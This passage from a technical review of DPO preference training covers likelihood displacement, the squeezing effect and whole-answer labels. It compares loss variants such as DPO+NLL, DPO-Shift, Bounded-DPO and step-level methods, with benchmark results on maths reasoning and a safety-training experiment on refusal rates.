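The most worrying example comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model being trained and labelled refusals as better than compliance. If both answers were of the same type, they used a small reward model to choose between them. Both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal over another. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on the test prompts fell by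 similar amounts.

The team then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Training on these raised the refusal rate above its starting point. Simply training less, on fewer pairs, would only have made the fall smaller, so the rise suggests that the similar pairs were causing the damage.

### The squeezing effect

A different mechanism operates when the rejected answer is one that the model would hardly ever write. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied what happens to all the other options when training pushes one of them down. Lowering a token's log-probability reduces its own logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The most probable token therefore gets the biggest boost. With four tokens and one large step against the least probable, the arithmetic is:

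| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.60 | 71% |
| B | 25% | +0.25 | 21% |
| C | 10% | +0.10 | 7% |
| D (rejected) | 5% | −0.95 | 1% |

D started with only 5 points of probability and lost about 4, yet A gained 11. The other 7 or so came from B and C, even though their logits rose. If B is the start of the chosen answer, pushing D down has made B less probable. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token is already improbable and the model concentrates its probability on a few options, as pretrained models usually do.

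DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, which offsets some of the squeezing. Where both answers share the same preceding text, the boosts to other tokens cancel if training can adjust each logit freely. Squeezing should therefore matter mainly after the answers diverge. In their DPO runs, Ren and Sutherland tracked a range of answers similar to the chosen and rejected ones, and none became more probable. They suggest that the lost probability goes to whatever was already most likely under the model, and that this may be why models sometimes repeat the same phrase after DPO.

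*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies this analysis to models that process images and text. It attributes squeezing specifically to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks far below the chosen one but that still produce a large, noisy gradient. On this view, the problem is the uncontrolled gradient from rejected answers, not preference training itself. The side effects of making answers less probable are not confined to DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that samples new answers during training, and proposes a score for spotting harmful tokens before each update.

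Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) describe a similar pattern during training in *3D-Properties*. The rejected answer's probability drops drastically, DPO degrades into merely suppressing rejected answers, and probability spreads to answers outside the dataset. They illustrated this with a tiny network that had four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses became more probable early in training but less probable later, while responses that appeared in no pair became more probable.

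The paper's explanation for the drastic drop is less convincing than the pattern itself. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability is larger than the derivative for the chosen answer, by the ratio of the chosen probability to the rejected one. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.02, the ratio is 10, and it grows as the rejected answer's probability falls. But training adjusts the model's logits, not its probabilities, and the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size. The paper's appendix also shows that the gradients on individual tokens are of similar size for both answers, so the imbalance partly comes from taking derivatives with respect to probability.

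Ren and Sutherland, like Yan and colleagues, expect on-policy pairs to do less harm, because the model gives its own answers a reasonable probability and squeezing is then weaker. Yet both the refusal experiment and the DPO run in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 18.9 points on GSM8K used on-policy pairs. One likely reason for the harm is that two answers from the same model tend to resemble each other, which can make entanglement stronger.

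### One label for a whole solution

These mechanisms affect reasoning because DPO applies one label to every step of a solution. Consider this problem: a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens, throws away 6 broken pens and shares the rest equally among 5 pupils. How many pens does each pupil get? Here are a correct and an incorrect solution, with the changes that the mechanisms above predict:

| Part of the solution | Chosen | Rejected | Expected effect of DPO |
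|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 3 × 12 = 36. | 3 × 12 = 36. | None, because the text is identical |
| Subtraction | 36 − 6 = 30. | 36 − 6 = 32. | "30" becomes more probable and "32" less |
| Shared wording | Each pupil gets | Each pupil gets | Tends to become less probable |
| Division | 30 ÷ 5 = 6. | 32 ÷ 5 = 6.4. | The correct division 32 ÷ 5 = 6.4 becomes less probable |

The only error is in the subtraction, but the preference label applies to the whole response. An opening that is identical in both responses does no harm, because its log-probabilities cancel in the margin. But DPO can lower the probability of both a harmless phrase and a correct calculation that come after the error.

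Suppose the rejected solution had instead opened with "12 + 12 + 12 = 36". This step is also correct, but its text differs from the chosen solution, so the gradients no longer cancel. At the start of training, with β = 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, the loss scales the gradient of every token's log-probability by 0.05, pushing the log-probabilities up in the chosen solution and down in the rejected one. The correct addition is pushed down by the same factor as the faulty subtraction. DPO therefore penalises a correct early step whenever it appears in a different form in a solution that later goes wrong.

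DPO is more likely to discourage a valid approach than to damage basic arithmetic, because it changes a token's logit in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability. The logit of an almost certain token therefore changes very little. If the model gives "36" a probability of 0.99 after "12 + 12 + 12 =", the factor is only 0.01. If it gives the first "12" a probability of 0.3, because the solution could equally well have started with multiplication, the factor is 0.7.

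Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, sampled many solutions to each maths problem from a reasoning model, and frequently found steps with the same meaning in both chosen and rejected candidates, often at similar points. Their method can also reject a correct solution because it is much longer than the chosen one, in which case every penalised step may be valid. Partly because of gradient entanglement, they added an NLL term to DPO. Their 7-billion-parameter model then wrote shorter solutions, and its accuracy on a 2024 competition set rose from 54.8% to 58.3%. Penalising correct steps did not prevent this improvement, but the NLL term may have protected the model.

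Whole-answer labels can work better across many pairs than in a single pair. If a correct step appears in 80% of chosen solutions and 60% of rejected ones, DPO raises its probability more often than it lowers it, other things being equal. A faulty step will appear mostly in rejected solutions, so DPO mostly lowers its probability. This averaging helps explain how DPO on correct and incorrect solutions can raise maths scores. It works less well if the dataset is small or if each valid approach appears only a few times. Step-level methods are meant to avoid the problem by finding where a solution goes wrong.

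### A larger margin can go with worse logic

Since the margin can grow in so many ways, a large one is weak evidence of whether the model reasons well. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested this by training Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B with 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1. For each β, Pollanen trained a fresh copy of the base model for 200 DPO steps, with four examples per step, then measured how much more probable correct answers were than incorrect ones on a few fixed test questions, called probes. A positive score means that the correct answers were more probable.

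In LLaMA-2-7B, runs with larger final DPO margins tended to have worse logic scores (correlation −0.91), so a developer who selected the model with the largest margin would have got one of the worst at logic.

The correlation is strong but based on very few questions. The logic score averages three probes, and the other abilities have between two and four each. The same correlation was +0.27 in Mistral-7B. Pollanen describes logic in LLaMA-2-7B as "frozen" across the sweep, so the −0.91 comes from small changes in the score. Each run also had a different β, which could have affected the margin and the logic score separately. The runs started from base models without SFT, and Pollanen doesn't name the preference dataset.

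Results for Mistral-7B varied a lot with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. In the main series of runs, its logic score was above zero at only three values of β (0.008, 0.010 and 0.012), and never higher than +0.16. Five runs at β = 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, nearly as large as that highest score. At β = 0.010, the main run scored +0.04, while the average of five runs was +0.29. Chance may therefore explain much of the narrow "pocket" of good logic that the paper describes. The arithmetic score stayed between 2.3 and 2.8 at every β, so reasoning doesn't seem to have collapsed in general.

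The paper also says that Mistral's GSM8K accuracy peaked at β = 0.02 while its logic score was "strongly negative", but its table gives a logic score of −0.02 there, which is practically zero. Pollanen also trained Mistral-7B at β = 0.02 and then at 0.01, and got a worse logic score than from training at 0.01 alone (−0.12 against +0.29). The paper concludes that a high β does lasting damage, but the two-stage runs also had twice as many training steps, which could explain the difference.

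Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to satisfy the preferences, which is the opposite of its role in DPO's derivation and of what Qu and colleagues observed. Pollanen's measurements hold under either reading, but a warning against "high alignment pressure" doesn't necessarily mean that β should be smaller in other papers' setups.

### Does lost probability explain lost reasoning?

If lowering the probability of correct solutions harmed reasoning, maths scores should fall when those solutions lose probability and hold up when they don't. Yan and colleagues measured both in the same models, and their results don't fit this prediction. They trained Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B on maths pairs from four combinations of sources. The chosen solutions came from either the 33B model or the MATH dataset, and the rejected ones from either the 33B model or a weaker Qwen model. The team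 treated the 33B model's answers as on-policy for the 13B model too, because the two had the same training data. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers to 2,000 test problems, using the standard solutions as a reference.

The table shows the average log-probability per token of the chosen solutions for the 13B model, and the share of its test solutions that GPT-4 marked as fully correct. That share was 6.0% before DPO.

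| Chosen solutions | Rejected solutions | Chosen log-probability before | After | Fully correct after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.918 | −0.968 | 7.9% |
| MATH dataset | Baichuan2-33B | −1.678 | −1.627 | 4.8% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | −0.946 | −0.879 | 4.3% |
| MATH dataset | Qwen | −1.747 | −1.662 | 3.2% |

The maths score rose only when both solutions came from the 33B model, which was also the only case in which the chosen solutions lost probability. They lost about 5% per token, the same rate as in the 148-fold example, but this didn't stop the model from finding correct solutions. In the other three cases, the chosen solutions gained probability and the score fell. For the 33B model, the score rose in all four cases, from 25.7% to between 28.2% and 29.9%. The best result again came from the only case in which the chosen solutions lost probability,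 though the loss was tiny.

A solution from the dataset is only one of many ways to solve a problem, and the model might never have written it. Making it more probable doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, nor does accuracy necessarily drop when one of the model's own solutions becomes less probable, if the probability goes to other correct solutions. Yan and colleagues attribute their results to how fast the probability of the rejected solutions fell, since it fell most slowly in the best-scoring case. But it fell second most slowly when the 13B model got its worst score, so this doesn't explain the whole ranking either.

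Displacement is therefore not a reliable sign of harm. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved chat models even though displacement is widespread, and they conclude that displacement may often be benign. Their refusal experiment is the best evidence that displacement can cause serious harm, because removing the similar pairs reversed the result. But that experiment measured refusals, which can turn into compliance within the first few words. A wrong step in a maths solution may work similarly, but the experiment didn't test this.

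A drift towards chat style is a plausible alternative explanation for the GSM8K losses. It fits the SimPO-trained Llama model's results on the two MMLU tests well, since the score fell mainly when the model had to write out its answer. But style and displacement are hard to separate because answer length affects both. In UltraFeedback, pairs with high CHES scores often have a longer rejected answer, while pairs with low scores often have a longer chosen answer. The pairs that raise the chosen answer's probability are therefore often the same ones that train the model to write longer answers.

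The chat pairs may also contain too little reasoning. If few pairs depend on a correct calculation, nothing in the loss corrects a change that happens to damage arithmetic. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO on answers to the same chat prompts left Gemma-2-9B's GSM8K score intact, and with SimPO the damage to Llama-3-8B-Instruct depended heavily on the learning rate. But it helps explain why training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions usually improves maths.

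To test directly whether displacement is the cause, researchers would need to record the log-probability of each step in correct GSM8K solutions while a model trains on chat pairs. Displacement would become the leading explanation if the probability of the necessary steps fell before accuracy did, whereas drift in style would if only the wording around those steps changed. The measurements above track answers to the training prompts or to a few probes, so the cause of the large Llama 3 losses remains unresolved.

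## Which changes to DPO preserve reasoning?

The best-supported way to protect reasoning is to change the training procedure, with or without a new loss. Teams have raised maths scores by training a model on its own correct and incorrect solutions, in several rounds and at a low learning rate. Adding a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term to the loss helped in some experiments and hurt in others. The evidence for most other changes to the loss comes from the teams that proposed them.

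Nearly all the reasoning results come from training on maths problems, but the largest losses described earlier followed training on chat pairs. So a change that helps a model learn from maths pairs may not stop training on chat pairs from making it worse at maths.

### Adding an NLL term

The simplest response to likelihood displacement is to train the model to reproduce the chosen answer while DPO compares it with the rejected one. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this loss for each pair:

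$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+NLL}}=-\log\sigma(m)\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen answer and α sets the strength of the NLL term. This term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, and it keeps raising that answer's probability even when the margin is so large that the DPO term has almost no effect.

Pang's team started from Llama-2-70B-Chat. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and the team paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. Each round started from the previous round's model and also used it as the reference model. The team set α = 1 and β = 0.1. They ran similar experiments on MATH and on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

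| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO+NLL, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO+NLL, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

Training ran for four rounds on GSM8K and three on the other two datasets. Adding the NLL term to DPO raised the GSM8K score by 11 points with the same pairs. Running SFT before DPO did not have the same effect, so the two losses apparently need to be applied together. The probability of the chosen solutions fell under plain DPO and rose with the NLL term.

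The comparison with rejected solutions also mattered. SFT on the chosen solutions made the rejected ones more probable too, presumably because right and wrong solutions to the same problem share much of their text. That may be why SFT alone reached only 65.2%.

The MATH results are less impressive. SFT alone reached 16.8%, and one round of DPO+NLL reached 17.7%. With 5,000 test problems, that difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so most of the first-round gain could have come from imitating correct solutions. Later rounds improved accuracy further. On GSM8K, at least, more data doesn't fully explain the improvement, because doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, while running a second round gave 78.0%.

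### When the NLL term hurts

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, tried the same term in a different setting and got the opposite result. Their models solved maths problems by writing Python code, reading the output and continuing, for up to six turns. They trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B on examples of such solutions, then ran three rounds of DPO on pairs sampled from the model. In a second experiment, they gave the model only 100 steps of SFT, enough for it to learn that it could use code, followed by one round of DPO.

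| Starting model | Benchmark | Before DPO | DPO | DPO+NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After full SFT | GSM8K | 77.5 | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| After full SFT | MATH | 46.1 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| After 100 steps of SFT | GSM8K | 50.8 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| After 100 steps of SFT | MATH | 23.7 | 27.9 | 30.1 |

The NLL term lowered the well-trained model's score by about two points on each benchmark and raised the undertrained model's by two or three. Each difference is only about 1.5 to 2.5 standard errors, but for each model the scores on both benchmarks changed in the same direction.

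Xiong's explanation also fits the results from Pang's team, whose Llama model had not had SFT on the maths problems. Imitating good solutions can help a model a lot when it has barely learned a task. Once the model has learned the task, further imitation helps little and makes its solutions less varied, which is a particular problem when those solutions supply the next round's pairs. With the NLL term, the fully trained model peaked in the second round and then got worse.

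The model trained with the NLL term gave correct solutions more probability, as expected, but the model trained without it was better at maths. At step 200 of the third round, the average log-probability of the chosen solutions was −126 with the term and −166 without it. This agrees with Yan's experiments, in which displacement was not a reliable sign of harm.

### How strong is the NLL term?

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, object that the NLL term tends to take over. In their analysis, the combined loss multiplies the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability by

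$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\alpha$$

With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the DPO part can never exceed 0.1, so the NLL part is at least ten times as large. The DPO part then shrinks as the margin grows, while α stays where it is. Cho's team illustrated the danger by training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO+NLL pushed the probability of the chosen answers towards 100% and moved the model a long way from its reference. (So many passes over so few pairs would encourage almost any model to memorise them, which makes this an extreme test.)

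The factor of ten doesn't apply to the loss that Pang and colleagues used, because their formula divides the NLL term by the length of the answer and Cho's does not. For a solution of 100 tokens, the NLL term with α = 1 contributes 0.01, compared with 0.05 from DPO at the start of training, and it becomes the larger of the two only once the margin exceeds about 2.2. Two papers can therefore both report α = 1 while their NLL terms differ a hundredfold in how strongly they push up a chosen answer of this length. Anyone copying α from one codebase to another needs to check whether each divides by length.

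### Limiting the push against the rejected answer

Other methods reduce what the model can gain by suppressing the rejected answer. The mildest comes from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*. They multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1. If r_w and r_l are the two implicit rewards, the margin becomes

$$m_{\text{shift}}=r_w-f\,r_l$$

The earlier example of gradient entanglement shows why this can help. In that example, ‖g_w‖² was 4, ‖g_l‖² was 9 and the dot product was 5, so a plain DPO step changed the chosen and rejected log-probabilities by −C and −4C. With f = 0.75, the changes are +0.25C and −1.75C. The chosen answer now gains probability, but the margin between the answers grows by 2C instead of 3C. Yang's team proved that a DPO-Shift step leaves the chosen answer more probable than a plain DPO step would whenever the dot product is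 positive. They also proved that it leaves a smaller margin whenever the dot product is smaller than ‖g_l‖². In a Llama-3-8B model after SFT, the dot product was positive for 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs and smaller than ‖g_l‖² for 82%.

The method clearly reduces displacement. After training with f = 0.95, the model's perplexity on chosen answers from the UltraFeedback test set was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after plain DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so these figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 22% and 5%.

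Chat quality improved much less. The best of 16 settings raised the MT-Bench score from 6.51 to 6.74 for Llama-3-8B and from 6.88 to 7.04 for Qwen2-7B. With f = 0.5, both models did worse than with plain DPO. For Qwen2-7B, none of the ten constant factors beat plain DPO, and the gain came from a factor that varied during training. Picking the best of 16 results on an 80-question benchmark makes some improvement likely by chance. A higher MT-Bench average also wouldn't show that a model had kept its maths ability.

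Cho and colleagues go further with Bounded-DPO, which puts a ceiling on what the rejected answer can contribute. They replace its probability under the trained model with a mixture of the trained and reference models:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

With λ = 0.5, this mixture can't fall below half the reference model's probability, however unlikely the rejected answer becomes. Making that answer less likely can therefore add at most β log 2 to the margin, or about 0.07 when β = 0.1. After that, the loss can fall further only if the chosen answer becomes more likely.

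An older method, DPO-Positive (Pal and colleagues, 2024), subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less probable than it was under the reference model. The methods are easiest to compare on the earlier example of displacement, in which the chosen answer's log-probability fell from −40 to −45 and the rejected answer's from −42 to −60, with β = 0.1:

| Loss | Before training | After both answers lose probability |
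|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.693 | 0.241 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.261 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.513 |
| DPO+NLL, α = 1, 100 tokens | 1.093 | 0.691 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.932 |
| DPO-Positive, penalty weight 5 | 0.693 | 1.463 |

This outcome raises only the last two losses, so only they rule it out as an improvement. It lowers the DPO+NLL loss, because the NLL term rises by just 0.05 while the DPO term falls by 0.45. However, the chosen solutions gained probability in Pang's experiments. Displacement isn't inevitable under a loss that permits it, because training can reduce the loss in many other ways.

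Bounded-DPO also guarantees that the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability, provided the loss for that pair never rises above its starting value. With λ = 0.5, the probability can fall by half at most, which is far less than a 148-fold drop. But training reduces the average loss over many pairs, so the loss for a single pair can still rise above its starting value, and the guarantee then no longer applies to that pair.

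The benefit for reasoning is less certain than the guarantee. Cho's team trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning pairs, and measured GSM8K accuracy:

| Loss | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| DPO+NLL | 26.9 |
| Plain DPO | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 30.0 |

They trained each model once. Bounded-DPO's 2.5-point advantage over plain DPO is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance, although Bounded-DPO also did better at every other value of λ they tried. The comparison doesn't include the model from before preference training, so it can't show whether plain DPO reduced the model's maths ability. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. It scored 74.3 on IFEval with Bounded-DPO and 72.7 with plain DPO, but IFEval tests instruction following, not reasoning.

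### Continuing SFT during preference training

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, argue that DPO depends too heavily on the SFT model it starts from. They asked a small Qwen model for 11 × 12 and trained it on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out the model's most probable answer, which was wrong. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the five incorrect ones, as it should, but it also raised the probability of the wrong answer they had left out. The squeezing effect would predict this, and it is a serious failure for maths because the model was already more likely to give that wrong answer than any other.

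Their method keeps SFT going while DPO runs. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\left(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}^{*}\right)+\gamma\max\left(0,\;\|g_l\|-\|g_w\|\right)$$

The second part penalises the model if its SFT loss is above the lowest value it could reach, written with a star. The training program estimates that value by running a few SFT steps on a separate copy of the model's main weights. The third part applies when the rejected answer's gradient is larger than the chosen answer's, which is when the chosen answer may lose probability. Preference training mostly updates adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the model.

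Jian's team tested the method on GSM8K with two small models:

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 5.1 |
| SFT | 44.3 | 50.5 |
| SFT, then plain DPO | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| SFT, then the modified method | 49.3 | 54.4 |

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, plain DPO wiped out everything the model had gained from SFT, while the modified method added five points. The difference on LLaMA-3.2-1B is smaller and comes almost entirely from the method's gain, since plain DPO did little damage there. (LLaMA's leap from 5.1% to 50.5% after SFT probably has more to do with writing answers in the expected form than with learning arithmetic.)

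These are the largest improvements over plain DPO among the methods that limit the rejected answer or extend SFT, but it's hard to know what caused them. The modified model gets more SFT than the others, and this extra training on correct solutions could raise its score even if it uses the preferences no better. The paper's explanation of the gradient penalty is also muddled. It describes the penalty as a safeguard against making rejected answers more probable, but by its own inequalities, when the chosen answer has the larger gradient, that answer is sure to gain probability and the rejected answer may gain some too.

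### Balancing the two pushes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, put most of these methods into one framework. Each of the losses pushes the chosen answer up with some strength d_w and the rejected answer down with some strength d_l. The methods differ only in how they set these two numbers. The equations for the two log-probabilities then show when training can lower the rejected answer without lowering the chosen one. If the dot product of the gradients is positive, the ratio of the strengths must lie in this range:

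$$\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{\|g_l\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

Below the range, the chosen answer loses probability. Above it, the rejected answer gains probability. Chen's team call the condition the disentanglement band.

In the example with values of 4, 9 and 5, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. Plain DPO weights both answers equally, so its ratio is always 1, which is below the band. DPO-Shift has a ratio of 1/f, which is inside the band for f = 0.75 but not for f = 0.95. For a solution of 100 tokens with α = 1 and β = 0.1, DPO+NLL starts at 1.2, just below the band. Its ratio then rises as the margin grows, because the NLL term stays constant while the DPO part shrinks. If the gradients stayed the same, the ratio would pass through the band and exceed 1.8, where the rejected answer starts to gain probability as well. This is a more specific objection to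 a fixed α than the concern that the NLL term dominates.

Chen's reward calibration adjusts the balance during training between raising the probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. It rescales the gradients without changing the original loss, so it works with DPO and many of its variants. The team report that the chosen and rejected probabilities separated more cleanly and that benchmark scores improved in several settings.

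Staying in the band can't be the whole solution for reasoning, though, because it controls the probabilities of the two answers in the pair, and the model may write neither at test time. Chen's team also accept that preserving the chosen answer isn't always the best outcome.

### Deciding which tokens deserve the blame

The changes so far keep one label for the whole answer. Step-level methods try to label the specific mistake instead. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) uses a model such as GPT-4 to find the first wrong step in a solution. It adds the correct steps before that one to the prompt, then uses only the wrong step as the rejected answer and a correct replacement step as the chosen answer.

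In the pens problem, the prompt would end with "3 × 12 = 36." The chosen step would be "36 − 6 = 30." and the rejected step "36 − 6 = 32." The loss would exclude the division 32 ÷ 5 = 6.4, so DPO would no longer train the model against a correct calculation. Cutting the solution off at the error also removes the later wording that both solutions share, which is the text most likely to lose probability in the single-token analysis.

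The weak point of step-level training is finding the error. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 accepted most of the wrong maths answers when it had no reference solution. If the judge marks a correct step as the first mistake, training penalises only that correct step.

One can find a wrong step without a judge by sampling several continuations from the end of each step and counting how many reach the right answer. If eight out of ten succeed after "36 − 6 = 30." but only one does after "36 − 6 = 32.", the latter step is probably wrong. The count is noisy, because the model may recover from an error or make a new one later, and this method requires many more samples. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains a reward model to score steps automatically and uses the scores to weight every step in the loss, not only the first wrong one.

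Direct Q-function Optimization (2024) moves further from DPO by treating writing a solution as a series of decisions. It learns a Q-function, an estimate of the reward to expect after each decision, and represents it with the language model's own probabilities. The method can learn from individual solutions with known results, so it doesn't need preference pairs, but it needs an additional model to estimate how promising each partial solution is.

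Xiong's experiments include a simple test of whether it matters which tokens the label covers. The solutions contain the output of Python programs, which the model didn't write. Ordinary DPO treats that output as part of the answer and trains the model to predict or avoid it, while the multi-turn version leaves it out of the loss. The table gives GSM8K and MATH accuracy after several rounds of each.

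| Base model | GSM8K: ordinary DPO | Multi-turn DPO | MATH: ordinary DPO | Multi-turn DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 81.7 | 83.9 | 48.9 | 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-it-7B | 79.1 | 81.5 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.8 | 82.3 | 45.1 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-it-9B | 85.2 | 86.3 | 53.1 | 54.5 |

The multi-turn version does better in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 2.5 points. Leaving out tokens that the model didn't write is easier than deciding which of its own steps are wrong, because the positions of those tokens are known. The result supports the idea behind step-level training, but doesn't show that a judge can find errors accurately enough to make it work.

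### Changing how length and ranking count

LD-DPO, a method for controlling answer length, also changes how much some tokens count. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a longer answer tends to have more influence on the loss. In each preference pair, LD-DPO gives less weight to the tokens in the longer answer that go past the length of the shorter one. If one answer has 100 tokens and the other has 150, the last 50 might count at half weight. If they counted at full weight, LD-DPO would be the same as DPO.

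This could help if chat training lowers GSM8K scores by making answers longer and chattier. It looks riskier for pairs of maths solutions. The final answer usually comes at the end, so the method would give less weight to the tokens that an automatic check uses to decide which solution is correct.

Some methods drop the comparison between two answers. KTO takes answers labelled good or bad and raises or lowers the probability of each separately. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) also replaces DPO's relative ranking, and trains on solutions close to what the model would write itself. Chen's framework gives a reason to expect an advantage when the two updates don't depend on a shared margin, because a large fall in the rejected answer's probability then no longer stops training from raising the chosen answer's probability.

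In Xiong's experiments, however, removing the ranking made little difference. Across the four base models, multi-turn KTO scored between 81.6% and 86.1% on GSM8K, and multi-turn DPO scored between 81.5% and 86.3%. DPO was 1.8 points ahead with Gemma-1.1, and the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other with each of the other three models. Both clearly improved on SFT. With on-policy pairs and a low learning rate, the shared margin doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle.

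### Repeated rounds and a lower learning rate

The learning rate had a much larger effect than most changes to the loss. In Xiong's preliminary experiments, a rate of 10 × 10⁻⁷ made the model's reasoning collapse after a few training steps, while DPO on the model's own solutions at 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 4 × 10⁻⁷ improved its reasoning. Meng and colleagues saw the same pattern for SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at almost the same rates. The agreement is more convincing because the two teams used different models, data and losses. But the same limit doesn't apply to every model, since Gemma-2-9B-it had no trouble with the higher rate.

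Training in rounds worked for both Pang's and Xiong's teams. After each round, the new model writes new solutions, so the wrong ones are mistakes it still makes. Xiong's team raised Gemma-1.1-it-7B's GSM8K score from 77.5% after SFT to 81.5%, 82.5% and 83.9% in successive rounds.

Xiong's team also tested several details of this procedure, each with three rounds of training:

| Procedure | GSM8K | MATH |
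|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure, β = 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| β = 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| β = 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| Original SFT model kept as the reference throughout | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| All solutions sampled from the newest model | 83.1 | 49.5 |

Updating the reference model after every round, as the standard procedure does, made the biggest difference, at 4 points on GSM8K. A fixed reference keeps pulling the model back towards its starting point. This may help in chat training, where the labels are less reliable, but here an automatic check supplied the labels, so the model could safely move further.

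The result in the last row qualifies the advice to use on-policy pairs. The standard procedure took 20 solutions per problem from the newest model and 10 from the previous round's model. Sampling only from the newest model gave slightly worse results, and its MATH score stopped improving in the third round. By then, 76% of the model's solutions were correct, up from 47% in the first round, and they had become more alike. Including solutions from the previous round's model restored some variety. These are strictly off-policy, but still much closer to the newest model's own solutions than answers from an unrelated model.

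DPO made correct solutions more frequent without making new problems solvable, a limit that a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Xiong's team let each model attempt every problem many times and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. Beyond about 16 attempts, the models trained with DPO solved no more problems than the SFT model. This is acceptable for someone who wants to preserve reasoning, but someone who wants to extend it will probably need better SFT data or a different method.

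### How well the gains hold up

Training in rounds on the model's own solutions, with automatic checks, has the best support. Pang's and Xiong's teams both got large gains this way on different model families, one with an NLL term and the other without. Two teams also warn about high learning rates, though one of them used SimPO. Neither finding settles what to do about chat pairs, which can't be checked automatically.

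The NLL term has had mixed results. It helped Llama-2-70B-Chat and the briefly trained Gemma model, hurt the fully trained Gemma model, and made no clear difference to Cho's small Qwen model. The closest evidence from chat training is on ORPO, which also includes an SFT loss, and Meng's and Qu's results for it conflict just as much. It makes sense to try the term when a model is new to the task, and otherwise to compare against a run without it.

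Cho and colleagues, an outside team, tested DPO-Positive, but its 1.6-point advantage over plain DPO on GSM8K could be due to chance. The results for Bounded-DPO, Stable Preference Optimization, reward calibration and DPO-Shift come from their own developers, and DPO-Shift's gains are in chat. Bounded-DPO has the clearest guarantee and Stable Preference Optimization the largest reported GSM8K gain, but both methods' reasoning scores come from models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

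## How much preference data does DPO need?

A few thousand preference pairs often produce most of the improvement, as long as nearly every pair has its own prompt. The smallest sets that have helped contain about 1,000 pairs. Beyond 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, some teams saw no further gain and others saw a slow, uneven one. Adding more rejected answers to the same prompts has helped little or not at all, and training for more than a few passes over the same pairs can make the model worse.

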